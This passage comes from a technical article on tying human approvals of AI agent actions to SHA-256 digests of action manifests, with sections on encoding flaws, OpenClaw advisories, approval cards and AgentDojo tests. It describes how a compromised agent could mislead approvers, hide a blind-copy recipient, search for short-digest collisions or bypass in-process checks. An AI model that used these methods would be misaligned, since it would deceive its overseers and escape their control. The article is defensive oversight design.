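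Fields can also go missing when software changes. Suppose the hashing code selects `tool`, `argv` and `cwd` from each manifest, and a later version of the tool adds a `dry_run` field. These two requests then have the same digest, although only the second changes the database:

```
{"tool":"migrate","argv":["orders"],"cwd":"/srv/shop","dry_run":true}
{"tool":"migrate","argv":["orders"],"cwd":"/srv/shop","dry_run":false}
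```

The remedy is to hash the whole manifest and reject any field that the schema doesn't define. The executor should also take all its inputs from the approved manifest. The migration will then fail if a designer forgets to include the table, an omission that might go unnoticed if the executor could get the table from somewhere else.

An automated test can change each field in turn and confirm that the digest changes. This finds fields that the hashing code skips, but it can't find details missing from the manifest.

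### Ambiguous encoding

A manifest can contain every necessary value and still be ambiguous if the program joins the values without marking where each one ends. The strings `ab` and `c` become `abc`, and so do `a` and `bc`:

```
printf '%s%s' ab c | sha256sum
printf '%s%s' a bc | sha256sum
```

Both commands print the same digest:

```
ba7816bf8f01cfea414140de5dae2223b00361a396177a9cb410ff61f20015ad
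```

Two different payments can produce the same hash if a program joins the amount and the account number without a separator. Paying 12 euros to account 3456 becomes `123456`, and so does paying 123 euros to account 456. SHA-256 works correctly, but it receives the same bytes both times, so an approval for 12 euros could also match the payment of 123 euros.

Amazon's cloud services once had this flaw. A customer's program signed each request with a secret key so that Amazon could check who had sent it. Percival (2008) explains in *AWS signature version 1 is insecure* that the scheme split each request into names and values, sorted the pairs by name, and joined everything without separators before signing. The requests `foo=bar` and `foob=ar` therefore had the same signature.

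The signature covered the characters of the request but not the boundaries between names and values. The flaw affected Amazon's SimpleDB database, its EC2 virtual machines and its SQS message queues. Percival noticed it on 1 May 2008, and Amazon announced a replacement in mid-December, after updating its servers, documentation and client libraries. The replacement, version 2, keeps the `=` and `&` signs in the signed text and encodes them differently when they occur inside a name or value.

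According to *Enigma rotors* (2008), a blog post on Amazon's change, the first drafts of OAuth, a standard for giving one service access to another, had a similar flaw that reviewers quickly removed. Amazon has since replaced version 2 as well. Its S3 storage service accepts only version 4 in regions opened after 30 January 2014, according to AWS's documentation.

A separator alone doesn't remove the ambiguity if it can also occur inside a value. With a vertical bar between values, `a|b` and `c` become `a|b|c`, and so do `a` and `b|c`. Length prefixes like those in DSSE avoid this:

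```
"ab", "c"     2:ab1:c
"a", "bc"     1:a2:bc
```

The colon marks the end of the length, so a digit at the start of a value can't be read as part of the length. Both sides must measure length in the same unit, because `é` is one character but can take two or three bytes.

Developers can use TupleHash, a function based on the SHA-3 standard, instead of inventing such a format. It hashes a list of strings together with the length of each. NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (2026) announced a draft revision of the publication that defines TupleHash. The revision adds a way to process data in pieces when its total length is not known in advance.

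Length prefixes preserve the values but not their names. Suppose a tool deletes old logs and accepts an optional `before` date or an optional `after` date. If the program hashes only the values it received, both of these requests become `10:2026-01-01`:

```
{"before":"2026-01-01"}
{"after":"2026-01-01"}
```

One request deletes the logs from before the new year, and the other deletes everything since. Fixed field names distinguish the two requests. JSON also marks where each string ends and escapes quotation marks inside it, so the fields and string boundaries are both unambiguous in a manifest hashed with JCS. Toraman's test data includes a case in which someone swaps the action's identifier and name, which a correct program must reject.

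This protection covers only values in separate fields. If a developer joins an amount and an account number into one string before putting them in a JSON object, JCS leaves the ambiguous string unchanged.

### Domain separation

The same bytes can also mean different things in different places. Suppose the approval system lets people confirm receipt of a file by signing its digest. Someone sends the developer a text file containing only the 92 bytes of the short migration manifest. Its digest is D1, so a signature confirming receipt could also pass as an approval to run the migration.

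Domain separation prevents this by adding a different label to the input for each purpose:

```
SHA-256("FILE-RECEIPT-V1"    ‖ 0x00 ‖ file bytes)
SHA-256("ACTION-MANIFEST-V1" ‖ 0x00 ‖ manifest bytes)
```

A file and a manifest that contain the same bytes now have different digests, so the version label `ACTION-MANIFEST-V1` also separates manifests from other kinds of record.

The final input to Toraman's NOA digest starts with the 26-byte tag `NOA-ActionDigest-v0.1-dig:`, followed by the 32-byte SHA-256 digest of the ten-field object. The tag ends in `dig` because the system hashes this value but never signs it. This distinguishes the value from the inputs that other parts of the system sign.

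Merkle trees need the same care because they hash both data and other digests. In Farley's draft, the issuer of a receipt can reveal one field and use a Merkle tree to prove that it belongs to the receipt, without revealing the others. The two kinds of hash in the tree start with different bytes:

```
data:            SHA-256(0x00 ‖ data)
pair of digests: SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left digest ‖ right digest)
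```

Without those first bytes, data consisting of two digests would have the same hash as the tree node above them. Farley also includes each field's name with its value, so nobody can present one field's value as another's.

The migration's project tree has a similar ambiguity. A file containing the exact text of the `sql` folder's record would have the same digest as the folder, S. Replacing the folder with that file would still change the root digest, R, because the root record labels every entry as `file` or `dir`. Without those labels, the replacement could leave R unchanged.

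### Lossy normalization

Normalization converts different spellings of a value to one form, and it loses information if the spellings could lead to different actions. Large whole numbers are a simple example. Consider two requests to archive a customer's order:

```
{"order_id":9007199254740992}
{"order_id":9007199254740993}
```

JavaScript rounds the second order number to the first, so a JavaScript checker computes the same digest for both requests. A Python executor keeps the exact number and archives a different order in each case. The gaps between doubles widen above 2^53. Around 10^18, neighbouring doubles are 128 apart, so roughly 128 consecutive order numbers share one value.

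Storing identifiers as strings, as the migration manifest does, solves this only if the program that reads the request also rejects large unquoted numbers. If the program rounds the number first and then adds quotation marks, the string will contain the wrong order number.

OpenClaw's earlier mismatch between displayed commands and executed argument lists came from how it handled spaces. According to OSV's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), the approval check removed spaces from the ends of arguments but the runtime kept them, so the approval did not cover those spaces.

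On Linux, a trailing space can be part of a file name, so these commands read two different files:

```
["cat", "notes"]
["cat", "notes "]
```

After trimming and joining, both become `cat notes`. OpenClaw fixed the mismatch in version 2026.2.25.

The two databases that list this flaw rate its severity differently. OSV scores it 4.8 out of 10, while GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) gives it 8.8 on the same scale. OSV assumes that an attack is difficult and needs a user to do something, and GitLab assumes neither. The flaw's severity therefore depends partly on who can influence the agent's commands in a particular installation.

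According to OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026), OpenClaw's approvals could also omit some Windows-style environment variables because the approval check and the machine running the command normalized variable names differently.

Windows permits names that a check designed for Unix might reject, such as `ProgramFiles(x86)`. Suppose a check drops every name that contains parentheses:

| Requested variables | What the check hashes | What the program receives |
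|---|---|---|
| `LANG=C`, `Title(Report)=March` | `LANG=C` | `LANG=C`, `Title(Report)=March` |
| `LANG=C`, `Title(Report)=April` | `LANG=C` | `LANG=C`, `Title(Report)=April` |

The digest stays the same when the report's title changes. OpenClaw 2026.4.2 makes approval use the same normalization as execution. A system could also reject names it doesn't recognize instead of dropping them, which is safer because the request fails visibly.

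Both flaws came from normalizing a value for the check and then executing the unnormalized value. Let N be the normalization function, x the approved request and x′ the request that arrives later. The check accepts x′ if N(x′) = N(x). If the executor runs N(x′), it runs the normalized request that the person approved, even if N discarded something. If it runs x′, that request can differ from x in anything N discarded.

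Removing spaces would therefore have been safe if OpenClaw had also executed the trimmed arguments. A command that needed a file name ending in a space would have failed or read the wrong file, but the approver and the executor would have used the same name. ASU's conversion of email addresses to lower case is likewise safe because the gateway executes its stored descriptor. In principle, a mail server can treat `Anna@example.com` and `anna@example.com` as different mailboxes, but ASU sends the message to the address that the person approved.

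### Parser disagreement

Even if nothing changes the text of a request, two programs can read it differently. JSON syntax allows the same field name to appear twice in an object, and the JSON standard only recommends against it. Python's and JavaScript's standard parsers keep the last value, while some other parsers return the first:

```
Text received                    {"table":"orders","table":"customers"}
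Checker that keeps the first     {"table":"orders"}
Executor that keeps the last     {"table":"customers"}
```

The checker canonicalizes its version, computes the digest for `orders`, and finds a valid approval. If it then passes the original text to the executor, the `customers` migration runs.

Hashing the stored bytes doesn't prevent this. If the request contained both values, `orders` and `customers`, from the start, the bytes never change and the digest always matches. But the program that prepares the approval card may read `orders` while the executor reads `customers`.

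JCS forbids duplicate names, but a JCS library may receive the data too late to notice them. Many such libraries take an object that another parser has already produced, and that parser may have discarded one of the values. The parser that first reads the text therefore has to reject duplicates. Python's standard library makes this possible with a small function:

```
import json

def reject_duplicates(pairs):
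    names = [name for name, value in pairs]
    if len(names) != len(set(names)):
        raise ValueError("duplicate field name")
    return dict(pairs)

request = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=reject_duplicates)
```

The function receives each name after Python has decoded it, so it can detect that `"table"` and `"\u0074able"` are the same name in JSON. A simple search of the text would miss the duplicate.

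Names that differ only in capitalization need another check. `reject_duplicates` accepts `{"table":"orders","Table":"customers"}` because the two names are different. The long-standing JSON parser in Go's standard library ignores case when matching names to a program's fields, so a Go executor could use `customers`. A schema that accepts only exact, known names would reject `Table`. Security researchers were still reporting disagreements between widely used parsers in 2025 and 2026.

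Amazon fixed a similar problem in how some of its services parsed SOAP, an older XML format for requests between programs. AWS's *Reported SOAP Request Parsing Vulnerabilities* (2011) says that the parsing errors could have led those services to process requests with duplicate message elements or missing signatures. Amazon said that the errors had affected no customers.

The remedy is to parse the request once, reject anything ambiguous, and use the resulting object for the approval card, the hash and the execution. No component should parse the original text again. If the executor runs on another machine, the gateway can send it the canonical bytes of the approved manifest. Each name appears only once in those bytes, so the executor doesn't have to choose between two values for the same name.

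OpenClaw adopted part of this approach after a flaw in its handling of Windows commands. According to OSV's *GHSA-5v6x-rfc3-7qfr*, the approval text could omit arguments at the end of a command, and the node would still execute the command with them. The fix includes the full command in the approval text and uses the same code to validate the command, match it to an approval and prepare the text for execution and the log. This prevents the three steps from applying different rules, although a mistake in the shared code would now affect all of them.

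### Collisions and short digests

If the manifest and its encoding are sound, two different actions can produce the same hash only through a collision in the hash function. A hostile agent can search for a collision, for example by varying a comment in its own requests.

With N possible digests and q candidates, the chance that no two candidates match is about e^(−q²/2N). Setting this to one half gives

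q ≈ 1.18 × √N.

Finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash by brute force takes, on average, slightly more than 2^128 hashes. A billion machines, each computing a trillion hashes per second, would need about 11 billion years to compute 2^128 hashes.

Those numbers apply to the full digest. Approval screens and logs sometimes show only the first eight hexadecimal digits, which represent 32 bits:

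| Hexadecimal digits compared | Tries for an even chance that some pair matches | Average tries to match a given digest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77,000 | 4.3 billion (2^32) |
| 16 | 5.1 billion | 1.8 × 10^19 (2^64) |
| 32 | 2.2 × 10^19 | 3.4 × 10^38 (2^128) |
| 64 | 4.0 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^77 (2^256) |

At one million hashes per second, 77,000 tries take less than a tenth of a second, and 2^32 tries take about 72 minutes. This Python program hashes the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on until two of them share the same first eight digits:

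```
import hashlib

seen = {}
n = 0
while True:
    short = hashlib.sha256(str(n).encode()).hexdigest()[:8]
    if short in seen:
        print(seen[short], n, short)
        break
    seen[short] = n
    n += 1
```

It normally finishes within a second on an ordinary computer. The two numbers it prints have different full digests, so an enforcement point that compares all 64 digits can still distinguish them.

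A hostile agent needs a little more work than the table shows, because one request in the pair has to be harmless and the other harmful. Producing about 55,000 versions of each would still be trivial, and would give it an even chance of a match on eight digits.

The gateway can make the search harder by adding a fresh random value to the manifest after the agent submits it. The agent can't prepare a matching pair in advance because it doesn't know the value, so it has to match the digest of the request it already submitted. For eight digits, that takes about 2^32 tries, or 72 minutes on one computer. This is a weak defence if an approval can remain pending overnight.

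Short digests are useful as labels, such as for helping an operator find an entry in a log. In Farley's draft, the optional `verifier_sigil` field is a digest of eight hexadecimal digits that indicates which program checked a receipt, and the draft describes it as informational. An enforcement point should always store and compare the full digest. A database column that cuts SHA-256 digests to eight digits would remove most of their protection.

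### SHA-1 and SHA-2 in 2026

The most relevant attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 are chosen-prefix collisions, in which an attacker starts with two different texts and computes endings that give both the same digest. Since 2009, attackers have been able to do this for MD5 with about 2^39 operations. For SHA-1, researchers produced the first ordinary collision in 2017 and a chosen-prefix collision, which took about 2^63 operations, in 2020.

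Such a collision is easier to produce in files than in the manifest itself, because the computed endings look like random bytes, which many kinds of file can contain but a JSON manifest can't contain directly. A system that hashes its manifests with SHA-256 but identifies project files by SHA-1 could therefore run a different file from the one that was approved.

SHA-256 belongs to the SHA-2 family and processes each block of data in 64 steps. Researchers study its strength by attacking versions with fewer steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* described an actual collision for a version with 31 of the 64 steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, extended practical attacks to 35 steps.

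*Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then reduced the work for 36 steps to 2^58.1, low enough to find a collision in practice. Its attack on 38 steps needs 2^104.3 work, which is below the general limit of 2^128 but far out of reach. The method gave an effective attack on 39 steps of the related function SHA-512, but not of SHA-256.

This is fast progress, since the record for a practical attack was until recently 31 steps. But attacking 38 steps takes far more computation than attacking 36, and the full function has 64. None of these attacks makes a false match feasible in an approval system that uses the whole SHA-256 digest.

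AI has recently changed expectations about other kinds of cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected algorithms. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, understands that the advance affects at least one widely used public-key system. Public-key systems include digital signatures but not hash functions such as SHA-256.

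There is also some indirect evidence that hash functions will hold up better. In July, *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) discussed an attack that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, a widely used encryption method, and concluded that it posed no threat to the full version. AES is not a hash function, but like SHA-256 it relies on many rounds of mixing instead of one mathematical problem such as factoring. However, this evidence predates the December announcement. On 3 December, NIST (2026) called it "prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate projections in light of advances in AI.

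An approval system should therefore be able to change its hash function. Etcheverry and Ives include the function's name in each receipt so auditors can still check old receipts after a change. The enforcement point also needs its own short list of accepted functions. If it accepted any function named in a record, an attacker could choose MD5.

Signatures on approvals may need to change sooner. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the US government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Ed25519, the signature method that every implementation of Farley's draft must support, uses such a curve. Someone who could forge these signatures could sign an approval for any action's digest without needing a false match. For new systems, Farley's draft recommends ML-DSA-65, a signature method designed to resist quantum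 computers. Valsorda also advises moving to ML-DSA, and using 3072-bit RSA or the larger curve P-384 where that isn't yet possible.

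## Does the approver see what the hash covers?

Even if no two actions share a digest, a person can approve the wrong action because the screen describes a different one. A developer could read about `orders` but approve D2, the `customers` migration, and the enforcement point would find that approval valid.

Displaying the digest doesn't solve this. It could help only someone who already has a trusted copy to compare it with, and people are bad at comparing digests.

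### Comparing digests by eye

The messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp let users compare a 60-digit number computed from both people's encryption keys. If the numbers on the two phones differ, someone may be intercepting the messages. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie, 2023) tested how well people make this comparison. Each of the 162 participants compared 20 pairs of numbers: 12 identical pairs, 4 unrelated pairs, and 4 near-matches that differed in a single group of five digits.

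| Length of the numbers | Near-matches accepted as identical | Identical pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| 40 digits | 30.9% | 2.7% |
| 60 digits | 43.5% | 2.0% |

With 60 digits, 17 of 54 participants missed all four near-matches. These figures exclude anyone who accepted an unrelated pair. The participants had no other task, and one pair in five was a near-match. A developer who approves requests all day and never sees an attack would probably look less closely.

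The format of the digest strongly affects how often an attack succeeds. *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) tested eight formats on 661 people. A simulated attack succeeded 6% of the time with the best configuration and 72% with the worst.

An approval system can avoid the problem because the enforcement point compares every character itself.

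### Who writes the card?

Letting the agent describe its own action is the easiest way to get a readable prompt, but a compromised agent can write "migrate the orders table" while the manifest names `customers`.

Kodathala and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to another address and omits it from an otherwise accurate description of the action. A card generated from the manifest lists both addresses, so the approver can see the one the user didn't request.

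The security organisation OWASP catalogues such misleading prompts as "Lies-in-the-Loop". *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for agents that operate a web browser. The label on a web page's button can be as misleading as the agent's description, so the card takes the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit. The browser shows the card in its own interface, where the page can't change it. In a benchmark of 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A program simulated the approver, so the result shows that the card contained the necessary information, but not how often people would notice it.

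Generating the prompt outside the agent isn't enough if another untrusted party supplies the words. MCP's elicitation feature lets a tool's server put a question to the user. When Kodathala and colleagues tested it, the software passed on the server's text unchanged. Requests to pay 10 to one account and 10,000 to another looked identical, and both payments went through once the tester accepted. The MCP specification directs sensitive requests to a separate web page.

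### ASU's card rules

ASU's gateway generates the card from the same descriptor it hashes. Several of its rules prevent the card from presenting correct information in a misleading way.

- Values appear in quotation marks with their type, so the yes-or-no value `true` looks different from the text `"true"`. The quotation marks also expose the trailing space in `"notes "`.
- Characters outside an approved printable set appear as visible codes, and a long run of blank characters appears as a count. Without this rule, a card could contain a whole command while the screen showed only its harmless beginning.
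- The title lists every recipient, account, URL and path.
- Argument names that the agent chose appear in their own section with the prefix `arg.`. An argument called `Target` therefore can't pass for one of the card's own headings.
- The agent's explanation is collapsed at first, under a label that marks it as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code and found that its approval card also escapes invisible characters and limits the length of what it shows. An approved character set limited to English letters would turn ordinary names in other alphabets into unreadable codes.

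ASU also requires different manifests to produce different cards. If card(M) is the card for manifest M, then

M ≠ M′ implies card(M) ≠ card(M′).

A card that breaks this rule creates a false match, because two actions with different digests look the same to the approver. AP2's sample card does this when two merchants with different identifiers have the same display name. ASU's developers check the rule with an automated test. Printing the full digest on every card would trivially satisfy the rule, so the readable fields have to differ too.

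The rule lets the approver notice a change, but the change may still be easy to miss because it may be only one digit in an account number.

### What a long card can collapse

The full migration manifest has more than 30 values, too many for anyone to read on every run. A card for it could look like this:

```
EXEC on "app-01", database "db-prod-01", table "public.orders"

Risk notes     Production database
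               Runs outside a sandbox
Command        "python3" "migrate.py" "--table" "orders"
Folder         "/srv/shop"
Account        user 1042, database login "shop_migrator"
Project files  1 of 5 changed since the last approved run   [open]
Packages       same as in the last approved run             [open]
Environment    same as in the last approved run             [open]
Not covered    Python standard library, system libraries
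               and kernel on "app-01"

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED)                             [open]
```

Collapsing fields conflicts with the rule that different manifests must produce different cards, because two manifests that differ only inside a collapsed field look the same until someone opens it. One solution is to collapse a field only when its value is the same as in a run the approver has already accepted, and to state this on the card. If `PGHOST` changes, the environment section then opens automatically and shows the old and new values. The gateway must take the earlier values from its own records, because an agent that could supply them could make any change look familiar.

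The display should always show the command, the account, every target, any payment amount and a list of what the digest doesn't cover. Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of hiding too much, using a simulated approver that reads the main fields and misses some differences at assumed rates. When the display showed only the payee and the amount, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% for the full card. The short display left out details such as an email's text and extra recipients.

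ASU cuts off long values, adds a warning, and gives the approver a button to see the rest. For a destructive action, the page could also disable the "approve" button until the approver has opened the changed files, although they could open the files without reading them.

### Showing a file digest as a diff

The root digest R fixes the contents of all five project files, but it is as unreadable as any other digest. The gateway can make it readable by comparing the new files with those from the last approved run. It finds the changed files through the Merkle tree and shows a diff, in which a minus sign marks each removed line and a plus sign each added one:

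```
sql/orders.sql
-ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN gift_note text;
+DROP TABLE orders;
```

The command, folder and table name are the same as before. Only the diff shows that the migration would now delete the table.

A complete diff determines the new file exactly, because applying it to the old file can give only one result. This holds only if the gateway supplies the old file and the diff leaves nothing out. Many code review tools can hide changes in spacing, but in Python the indentation determines which lines belong to an `if`:

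```
 if backup_ok:
     archive(old_orders)
-    delete(old_orders)
+delete(old_orders)
```

The old version deletes the orders only after a successful backup, and the new version deletes them even if the backup fails. The two versions differ only in spacing, so a diff that ignored spacing would show no change. The diff should also follow the card's rules for invisible characters, since the agent may have written the file.

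On a first run there is no earlier version to compare with. If a colleague has already reviewed the code, the gateway can check that the files match the reviewed commit and show the commit and the reviewer's name. Otherwise the approver has to read the files in full. A line-by-line diff is useless for a compiled program or an image, and the card can show little more than the file's name, size and origin.

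People may approve a familiar command without looking at the file behind it. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project defines as `analyze`. Players approved this command 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address. They missed the game's three `npm run` threats 52.5% of the time on average, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of the same general kind.

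The command `python3 migrate.py` likewise doesn't show what is in the file. People might pay more attention to a diff inside the card than to a log above it, but the game didn't test that. The game also differed from real work, since players were in a hurry and about a third of the commands were threats.

### What a passkey signs

In ASU, the approver confirms the card on a phone with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the phone uses after checking the owner's fingerprint, face or PIN. Passkeys are based on W3C's *Web Authentication* (WebAuthn) standard, in which a website sends the phone a value called a challenge and the phone signs it. ASU computes the challenge from the manifest's digest and a few other values, so the signature covers the action.

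But the phone doesn't display the challenge. The approver sees the card on the web page, then a standard fingerprint prompt. If the page showed the card for `orders` and gave the phone the challenge for `customers`, the signature would be valid and the `customers` migration would run.

Kodathala and colleagues therefore list an honest page among the assumptions of their security proof. Without this assumption, they could still prove that the person's phone had signed the digest of the action that ran, but not that the person had approved that action. An auditor who later checks the signature has to trust that the page showed the person the action whose digest the phone signed.

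ASU reduces the risk by having the gateway serve the page directly to the phone, so the agent never handles it. The phone matters most if someone has compromised the agent's computer. In the ASU experiments, showing the same card on that computer worked almost as well as showing it on the phone, because none of the attacks interfered with the computer's display.

The first version of WebAuthn included an optional extension that let the signing device display a transaction's text. The second version dropped the extension, which no browser had implemented. In *Revised txAuthSimple extension*, Lindemann (2024) proposed a new form of it and pointed out that WebAuthn offered no way to show and approve transactions other than payments.

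Some browsers have a solution for payments. According to MDN's *Using Secure Payment Confirmation*, the browser shows the merchant, amount and payment method in its own window, and the device signs the data displayed there, so the merchant's page can't show one amount and obtain a signature for another. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) was still a draft in July, and Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation* lists support in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari. The feature doesn't cover database migrations, so approval of the `orders` card still depends on a page that displays the action accurately or on a trusted app that replaces the page.

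### Tests with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues measured the card's effect with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions are meant to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. They made 609 pairs, each with a user task and an attack, and replayed the resulting tool calls through their gateway. In each pair, the agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to perform the user's task.

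Two programs stood in for the person. One compared everything on the screen with what the user's task required, and the other believed the agent's text whenever it was visible. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| What the approver saw | Approver that compares with the task | Approver that trusts the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description only | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Payee and amount only | 0.05 | 0.18 |
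| ASU's card, with the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| ASU's card, without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For the comparing approver, the card prevented every attack that led to a prompt. The remaining 0.03 came from actions that the policy allowed without a prompt, such as fetching a web page. This approver is better than any real person because it knows exactly what the right card looks like. The other approver benefited from the card only when the explanation was removed. Real approvers probably fall between the two, which is a good reason to leave the explanation out unless people need it to understand the request.

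The same team tested 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers, a role that models already have in some products. Each model received the user's request and judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. All 15 approved the email with the blind copy based on the description alone, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. With the card, the models did worst on plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped, and caught 88% of them.

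Unlike the trusting program, the models did no worse when the card included the agent's explanation.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless actions, though they had refused none when shown the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test materials, which contained placeholders such as `<report placeholder>` instead of real message texts. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw explains little of the card's success against attacks, since the models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

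### Studies with people

None of the approvers in the ASU tests was a person. The nearest human evidence comes from cryptocurrency wallets, which ask their owners to sign requests that often look like computer code. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, gave one group an ordinary wallet screen and another group the same screen with a plain-language summary and a coloured risk label. Each participant decided whether to sign six requests:

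| Request | Risk | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with the summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a website | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Exchange tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

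The summary and label made people more willing to sign the safe requests and less willing to sign the dangerous ones. Overall, correct decisions rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. Some participants found the new screen crowded. The study can't separate the effect of the summary from that of the risk label, which participants mentioned most often. Its exact numbers may also be unreliable, because it reports two groups of 64 people but the percentages in the table fit groups of 52 and 51.

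People also approve unwanted actions that they understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 decided on every action from an accurate plain-language description, and they approved 40% of the unrequested actions (96 of 238). Thirty of them allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless, but 12 allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet. Nothing real was at stake, so people might be stricter with their own files. A more truthful card could not have prevented these approvals, because the descriptions were already accurate.

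A card might be more useful to the approver if it showed the consequences of an action as well as its contents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. For the migration, the gateway could add the time of the last backup of `db-prod-01`. It should get that time from the database provider, since an agent can be wrong about what is recoverable, as the agent in the Replit incident was.

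## Where is the hash checked, and what happens on a mismatch?

An accurate card lets the developer approve the right manifest, but the enforcement point still has to make sure that this manifest is what runs. The procedure is short:

```
def execute(approval_id, call):
    approval = approvals.load(approval_id)
    require(approval.status == "approved")
    require(now() < approval.expires_at)

    final_call = apply_defaults_and_wrappers(call)
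    manifest = build_manifest(final_call)
    digest = sha256(LABEL + canonicalize(manifest))
    require(digest == approval.digest)

    require(approvals.consume(approval_id))
    return run(manifest)
```

The function `require` refuses the action if its condition is false, and `LABEL` is the version label in front of the manifest.

`consume` marks the approval as used, and returns false if another process has already done so. It comes before `run` because the enforcement point could crash between the two. If the migration ran first, a crash could leave the approval unused, and a retry would run the migration again. With `consume` first, a crash means that the developer has to approve the migration a second time, which is less harmful than running it twice.

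`build_manifest` has to look up the current facts itself. If it copied the database's ID and the project's root digest R from the approved manifest, the digests would match whatever had happened to the database or the files. Toraman warns of a similar mistake in checking a NOA digest, where putting the expected tenant straight into the calculation would make the digests agree automatically. The verifier must recompute the digest with the tenant named in the documents, then separately check that this is the tenant it expects.

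### After the last rewrite

A runtime may change a command several times before it starts a process. Suppose the migration begins as a template, and the runtime adds a default option:

```
Template         python3 migrate.py --table {{table}}
Table filled in  python3 migrate.py --table orders
Default added    python3 migrate.py --table orders --mode apply
```

If the system hashed the template, `orders` and `customers` would have the same digest. If it hashed the second line, someone could change the default from `--mode check` to `--mode apply` without affecting the digest.

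The system must compute both the approved digest and the digest it is compared with from the final command line, after any rewrite. If it computes both before a rewrite, they match and the rewritten command runs without approval. If it computes only the approved digest before the rewrite, the two differ and every approval of a rewritten command fails.

The approval card also has to be generated from the final command line. According to OSV's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026), OpenClaw 2026.3.1 tried to make approvals stricter by replacing the program name at the start of a command with its full path. For some commands inside wrappers, this changed the meaning of the argument list, but the approval text still showed the old command. The person's approval therefore didn't cover the command that ran, which could execute a different local script. GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) dates the advisory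 to 3 March and rates the flaw medium, at 6.7 out of 10.

Version 2026.3.2 fixed the flaw. The advisory links to the code change but doesn't describe it. OpenClaw's later rule, which binds the exact argument vector it executes, addresses the same kind of error. Comparing digests can't detect this error if the rewrite happens before approval, because the command doesn't change afterwards and the digests match. A safer way to pin the program is to leave `argv` unchanged and record the program's location in a separate field, as the migration manifest does with `resolved`.

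Plug-ins can also change a tool call. In the agent framework CrewAI, developers can register hooks, which are functions that run before a tool does. Kodathala and colleagues found that a later hook could change the arguments that an earlier hook had approved. An approval check in such a framework has to run after every hook that can edit the call.

### Outside the agent's reach

A check inside the agent's process catches many bugs, but a compromised agent could replace the function that compares the digests. Kodathala and colleagues point out that approval callbacks in ordinary agent frameworks run in the agent's process. AegisAgent puts a check in its software development kits, libraries that run inside a developer's program. If the agent can alter that program, the check protects the tool only if a separate component, such as AegisAgent's gateway, also refuses unapproved calls.

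Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has a similar limit. According to the guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit enforces its rules in Python middleware that runs between the agent and its tools, not in the operating system's kernel. The project's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers.

Even a check on another machine is useless if the agent can bypass it. A deployment agent that has the database password can connect to `db-prod-01` with its own code and never submit a manifest. The UT Austin slides make the same point about a program that calls a web service directly, which isn't a tool call and so isn't subject to the permission rules for tools. The enforcement point should therefore hold the password, and the network should allow database connections only from processes that the enforcement point starts.

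Schrock considers a deployment strongest when the system that performs the action verifies the approval itself, as a bank could before releasing a payment. The draft assigns a weaker class to deployments that check only in middleware. For the migration, PostgreSQL has no built-in way to check an action manifest, so a gateway that holds the password is the closest practical equivalent.

The check also has to cover every route to the action. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for agent software in the content management system TYPO3, describes an earlier version that checked a digest of the reviewed request in one part of the interface. Another part, the Tool Playground, didn't receive the digest. A check in the shared code that executes the action would have covered both parts and any later interface.

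### Recompute, or run the stored manifest

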